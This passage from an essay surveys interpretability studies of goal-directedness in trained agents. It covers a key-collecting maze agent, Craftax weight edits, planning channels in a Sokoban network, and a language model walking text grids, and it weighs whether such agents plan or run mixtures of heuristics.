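A later experiment used a maze game in which an agent collects a blue, a green and a red key, always in that order, to reach a gem. The researchers trained a smaller network on the game, then placed the agent in a cross-shaped maze with no locks and one object in each arm. The agent could go straight to any object, but it collected the blue key first 93% of the time.

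They then added the same number to every activation in one layer. When they added 4.8, the agent collected the green key first 94% of the time, and when they subtracted 5.8, it went for the red key first 52% of the time. The shift changed which object the agent approached, but the agent could still navigate in both cases.

Strongly negative activations in this network mark regions that the agent still has to visit, and they fade as it collects the objects. In one channel, the average activation rose from −12.6 to −0.8 during a game. Adding a positive number to the activations therefore makes them resemble those from later in the game, when the agent already has the blue key and needs the green one. This doesn't explain why a negative shift favours the red key, and in an earlier layer a small positive shift favoured it instead.

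Editing one number is enough to choose a new target. But a small edit can select something long that the network already stores, just as a six-bit label can select a list of moves. Here the network could be storing an order of targets, a set of responses for each stage of the game, or both.

The researchers also set the activations to zero in three arms of the cross, and the agent always went to the fourth. It still avoided the edited arms when the objects were moved around. The variable seems to be a map of places worth visiting, rather than the name of an object or a fixed sequence of moves. The reported results count which object or arm the agent reached, so they don't show whether a planner uses this map. Testing that would require placing the agent on many squares after each edit and recording its moves. If only the moves near the edited region changed, local responses would explain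 the behavior better than a planner would.

### Changing goals through the weights

Researchers had less success with an agent that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. The agent is a transformer with about 5 million parameters and earns rewards for achievements such as gathering materials, making tools and fighting monsters. The researchers trained linear probes on the network's activations to predict what the agent would gather, craft or achieve next. These probes did well, but so did probes trained only on the raw observation, since the agent's surroundings and inventory often make the next step obvious. Steering the agent with the directions from the first set of probes didn't make it pursue other goals.

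They then changed the reward and trained copies of the agent further on twelve single tasks, such as killing cows or making torches, while discouraging large changes to the weights. For each task, they copied the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Copying between 500 and 50,000 weights was enough to make it perform as well as the retrained copy. They could usually combine the weights for two tasks, and the agent then pursued both.

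Published numbers give a rough estimate of these edits' length. Identifying one of 5 million weights takes about 22 bits and giving its new value takes 32, so changing 500 weights takes about 27,000 bits and changing 50,000 takes about 2.7 million. Choosing among twelve goals would take less than 4 bits if the network had a variable for them. The edits could probably be much shorter, because nobody searched for the shortest one, but nothing in the experiment points to a compact goal that a single planner uses. Training always used the same reward scheme, so it did little to favor storing the goal separately.

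The researchers concluded that the agent has partly adjustable reflexes, such as approaching coal when it is nearby, and found no long-range planning that they could redirect. Strengthening such a reflex would explain why the new weights work and why tasks with similar skills, such as hunting zombies and hunting skeletons, change many of the same weights. A stricter test would retrain the agent in only some kinds of situation and try the copied weights in others. If the new behaviour disappeared in those other situations, stored responses would be the better explanation. The reported test measured rewards over 1,000 episodes without separating familiar situations from unfamiliar ones.

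### Plans in Sokoban

The strongest evidence for planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes four boxes onto four targets. The agent can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Several teams have studied a recurrent network that was built without an explicit planning algorithm and repeats its internal computation a few times before each move.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe to predict, for each square of the board, which way the agent would next push a box off it, if ever. They trained another to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square. Each probe received only the activations at that square, yet it did far better than a probe given the same part of the raw board. When drawn as arrows, the predictions formed connected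 routes from boxes to targets.

To find out whether the network uses these routes, Bush and colleagues built puzzles with a short route and a long one. They changed the activations so that the probe would read "never" on the short route and an arrow towards the long one. They counted an edit as successful if the agent then solved the puzzle by the long route.

| Edited route | Vectors used | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
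|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's | From trained probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's | Random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's | From trained probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's | Random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random vectors serve as a control. Their success rates had standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points, so a few successful edits would have been weak evidence. The trained vectors did much better on average, especially in the last layer.

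A route could still follow from a more compact goal, such as "put this box on that target". In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) tested both kinds of variable on difficult puzzles. When they edited the direction a box would move, the agent followed the edit 49.3% of the time. That rate rose to 82.5% when they counted the best of the three alternative directions and excluded moves that would obviously trap a box. When they edited which target the agent would fill next, the corresponding figures were 4.6% and 13.2%.

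So the variable that steers the agent is a plan of moves. The target edits failed, but the network might still store the next target in a form that a linear probe can't edit. The plan contains much more information than a choice of targets. There are 24 ways to assign four boxes to four targets, which takes less than 5 bits to specify, while choosing one of four directions or "never" for each of 64 squares takes up to 149 bits.

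This is close to a compiled policy, except that the plan has moves only for squares the agent expects to use. The network appears to compute its plans rather than recall memorised ones, since it can plan for unfamiliar puzzles and improves its plans gradually. Both teams found that the plan gets better when the network has extra time before its first move. Taufeeque and colleagues also noticed that the agent sometimes walks in circles early in a puzzle, and that its plan improves faster then than at other times. Giving it six steps to compute without moving removed about 75% of these early circles.

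In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism from the network's weights. They identified 59 of its 96 hidden channels as path channels, which store future moves. Small filters extend a path forwards from a box and backwards from a target, one square at a time. Walls produce negative activations, which spread back along a blocked path and erase it. When the researchers made these activations positive in one puzzle, the network planned a route through a wall.

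They also removed the information that the path channels carry from one step to the next, and the share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6%. Removing it from the other 37 channels reduced the share by 10.5%. To match the number of channels, they repeated the test with 37 randomly chosen path channels, and the share fell by 41.3%. The network therefore relies on the stored plan in ordinary runs. Directly editing the channels for box moves steered the agent in 86.3% of cases, slightly more often than editing through the earlier probes, which had also given weight to channels that only correlate with the plan.

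These results are strong evidence that the network does not store a list of responses to whole puzzles. It applies the same filters to every square. It trained only on ten-by-ten boards, but it solved a 40-by-40 puzzle after the researchers strengthened those filters by a factor of 1.4. The original output layer, which has about 800,000 parameters, accepts only ten-by-ten boards, so a separate probe with 135 parameters chose the moves on the larger one. On medium-difficulty puzzles, the probe agreed with the original layer's move 77.9% of the time, so a much smaller mechanism can approximate that layer, though with many errors.

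The two papers by Taufeeque and colleagues differ on what kind of planning this is. In 2024, they reported with low confidence that the network doesn't search, meaning it doesn't generate several plans, evaluate them and pick the best. They had failed to find a value for each plan. In 2025, they argued that the path activations resemble such values, because they spread positive and negative information along a route and the strongest route suppresses the others. They call the network a mesa-optimizer, a learned system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning.

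Their account also shows why separating the goal from the planner can be awkward. Training penalised every step, so the network favours short routes, but the path activations don't record a route's length. A short route usually wins because it connects the box to the target first. A researcher who looked only for a goal variable would miss this tendency, which is part of the planner's timing. She also couldn't swap the aim of putting boxes on targets between runs, because it never changes. She could swap the targets' positions, from which the plan grows, but the 2025 paper's main intervention scores are for the channels that hold moves.

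### A language model on a grid

Language-model agents are harder to study because they can reason in words before they act. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, a text map of a grid and asked it to walk to a goal square. The grids were seven to 15 squares across, some open and others maze-like. Reflecting or rotating a grid made no significant difference to the model's performance, which is evidence that its responses weren't tied to particular layouts.

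A small non-linear probe, trained to recover the whole map from the model's activations, identified up to 75.7% of squares correctly, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. It usually marked several squares around the goal as the goal, but its best guess was on average less than two squares from the real one. After the model had reasoned, overall accuracy fell from about 75% to 60%.

The next move became easier to read at the same time. A separate decoder predicted it correctly 41.5% of the time from activations before the reasoning and 66.5% of the time from activations after it. The decoder got the first five moves right in at most 7.3% of cases, which is far above the 0.1% expected from guessing but too low to establish that the agent stores a detailed plan. The activations seem to shift from encoding rough locations towards encoding the next action, so a researcher could find something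 like a goal before the reasoning or something like a response after it.

Arghal and colleagues also tested whether the model's moves made sense on its own inaccurate map, as recovered by the probe. On average, 82.5% of its moves were optimal on that map, and about 58% of its mistakes on the real grid would have been correct there. But about 87% of its moves were optimal on the real grid, so the recovered map explained its behaviour less well than the real one did. The fit improved when they allowed up to ten possible positions for the agent and the goal. They interpret this as planning under uncertainty, but allowing more positions also makes it easier for a move to count as optimal. Repeating the test with ten random positions near the real ones would be a useful control.

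Their preliminary interventions don't identify a goal variable. They copied activations from grids in which the goal or the agent had moved. This affected the model's moves only when they replaced all layers at once, either where the model reads the grid or just before it answers. Editing single layers at the positions where they had trained their probes had no effect. Replacing every layer where the model reads the grid is much like showing it another grid, and replacing every layer just before the answer may copy the answer itself. To rule out a copied answer, they would need a single intermediate variable that passes the interchange test.

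### Are agents mixtures of heuristics?

Trained agents may instead be mixtures of heuristics, simple rules that apply in some situations and conflict in others. Mini and colleagues similarly describe the mouse as pursuing several context-dependent goals. Using only three distances, they could predict whether it would reach the cheese 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always predicting success.

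Their figures are enough to construct a rough two-part code. Recording which of 5,239 mazes ended with the mouse at the cheese takes about 0.86 bits per maze if the code uses only the overall success rate, and about 0.67 bits if it uses the three-distance rule and corrects the rule's errors. The rule therefore saves about 1,000 bits, and its four numbers take 128 bits to store at 32 bits each. So a description in which the mouse's goal depends on the maze is shorter than one in which it always wants the cheese and sometimes fails without explanation. But the code compresses only the outcomes, so it doesn't show how the network stores either goal.

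The cheese attracted the mouse more when the two were close in a straight line, even after accounting for the number of steps between them. Only the number of steps would matter to a planner that minimizes travel time, so Mini and colleagues suggest that seeing the cheese nearby triggers the pursuit. The evidence is modest, because leaving out the straight-line distance reduced accuracy by only 0.7 points, and in networks trained with other cheese regions its effect was sometimes zero and once reversed.

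Arghal and colleagues put a useless key in some of the language model's grids. The model picked it up in 17% of its attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. They suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the instructions didn't fully suppress this association. "Go to the goal square" describes most of the model's moves, but a complete description also needs a rule about keys.

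The Sokoban network is the best evidence that an agent can contain more than reflexes. Its filters build, revise and compare routes on unfamiliar boards, and the agent follows the result. Planning is valuable in Sokoban because a reflex that pushes a box towards the nearest target can make the puzzle unsolvable. Yet even this network may not be a pure planner. The researchers couldn't interpret 21 of its 96 channels, and some channels outside the plan seem to help with simpler move choices.

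It is easy to explain a surprising move by adding another rule to a mixture, so each rule has to save more bits than it takes to describe, and it should predict mistakes that a single goal and planner wouldn't make. The rule about keys passes the second test, because a model whose only goal was to reach the goal square wouldn't be expected to move toward a useless key in so many of its mistakes.
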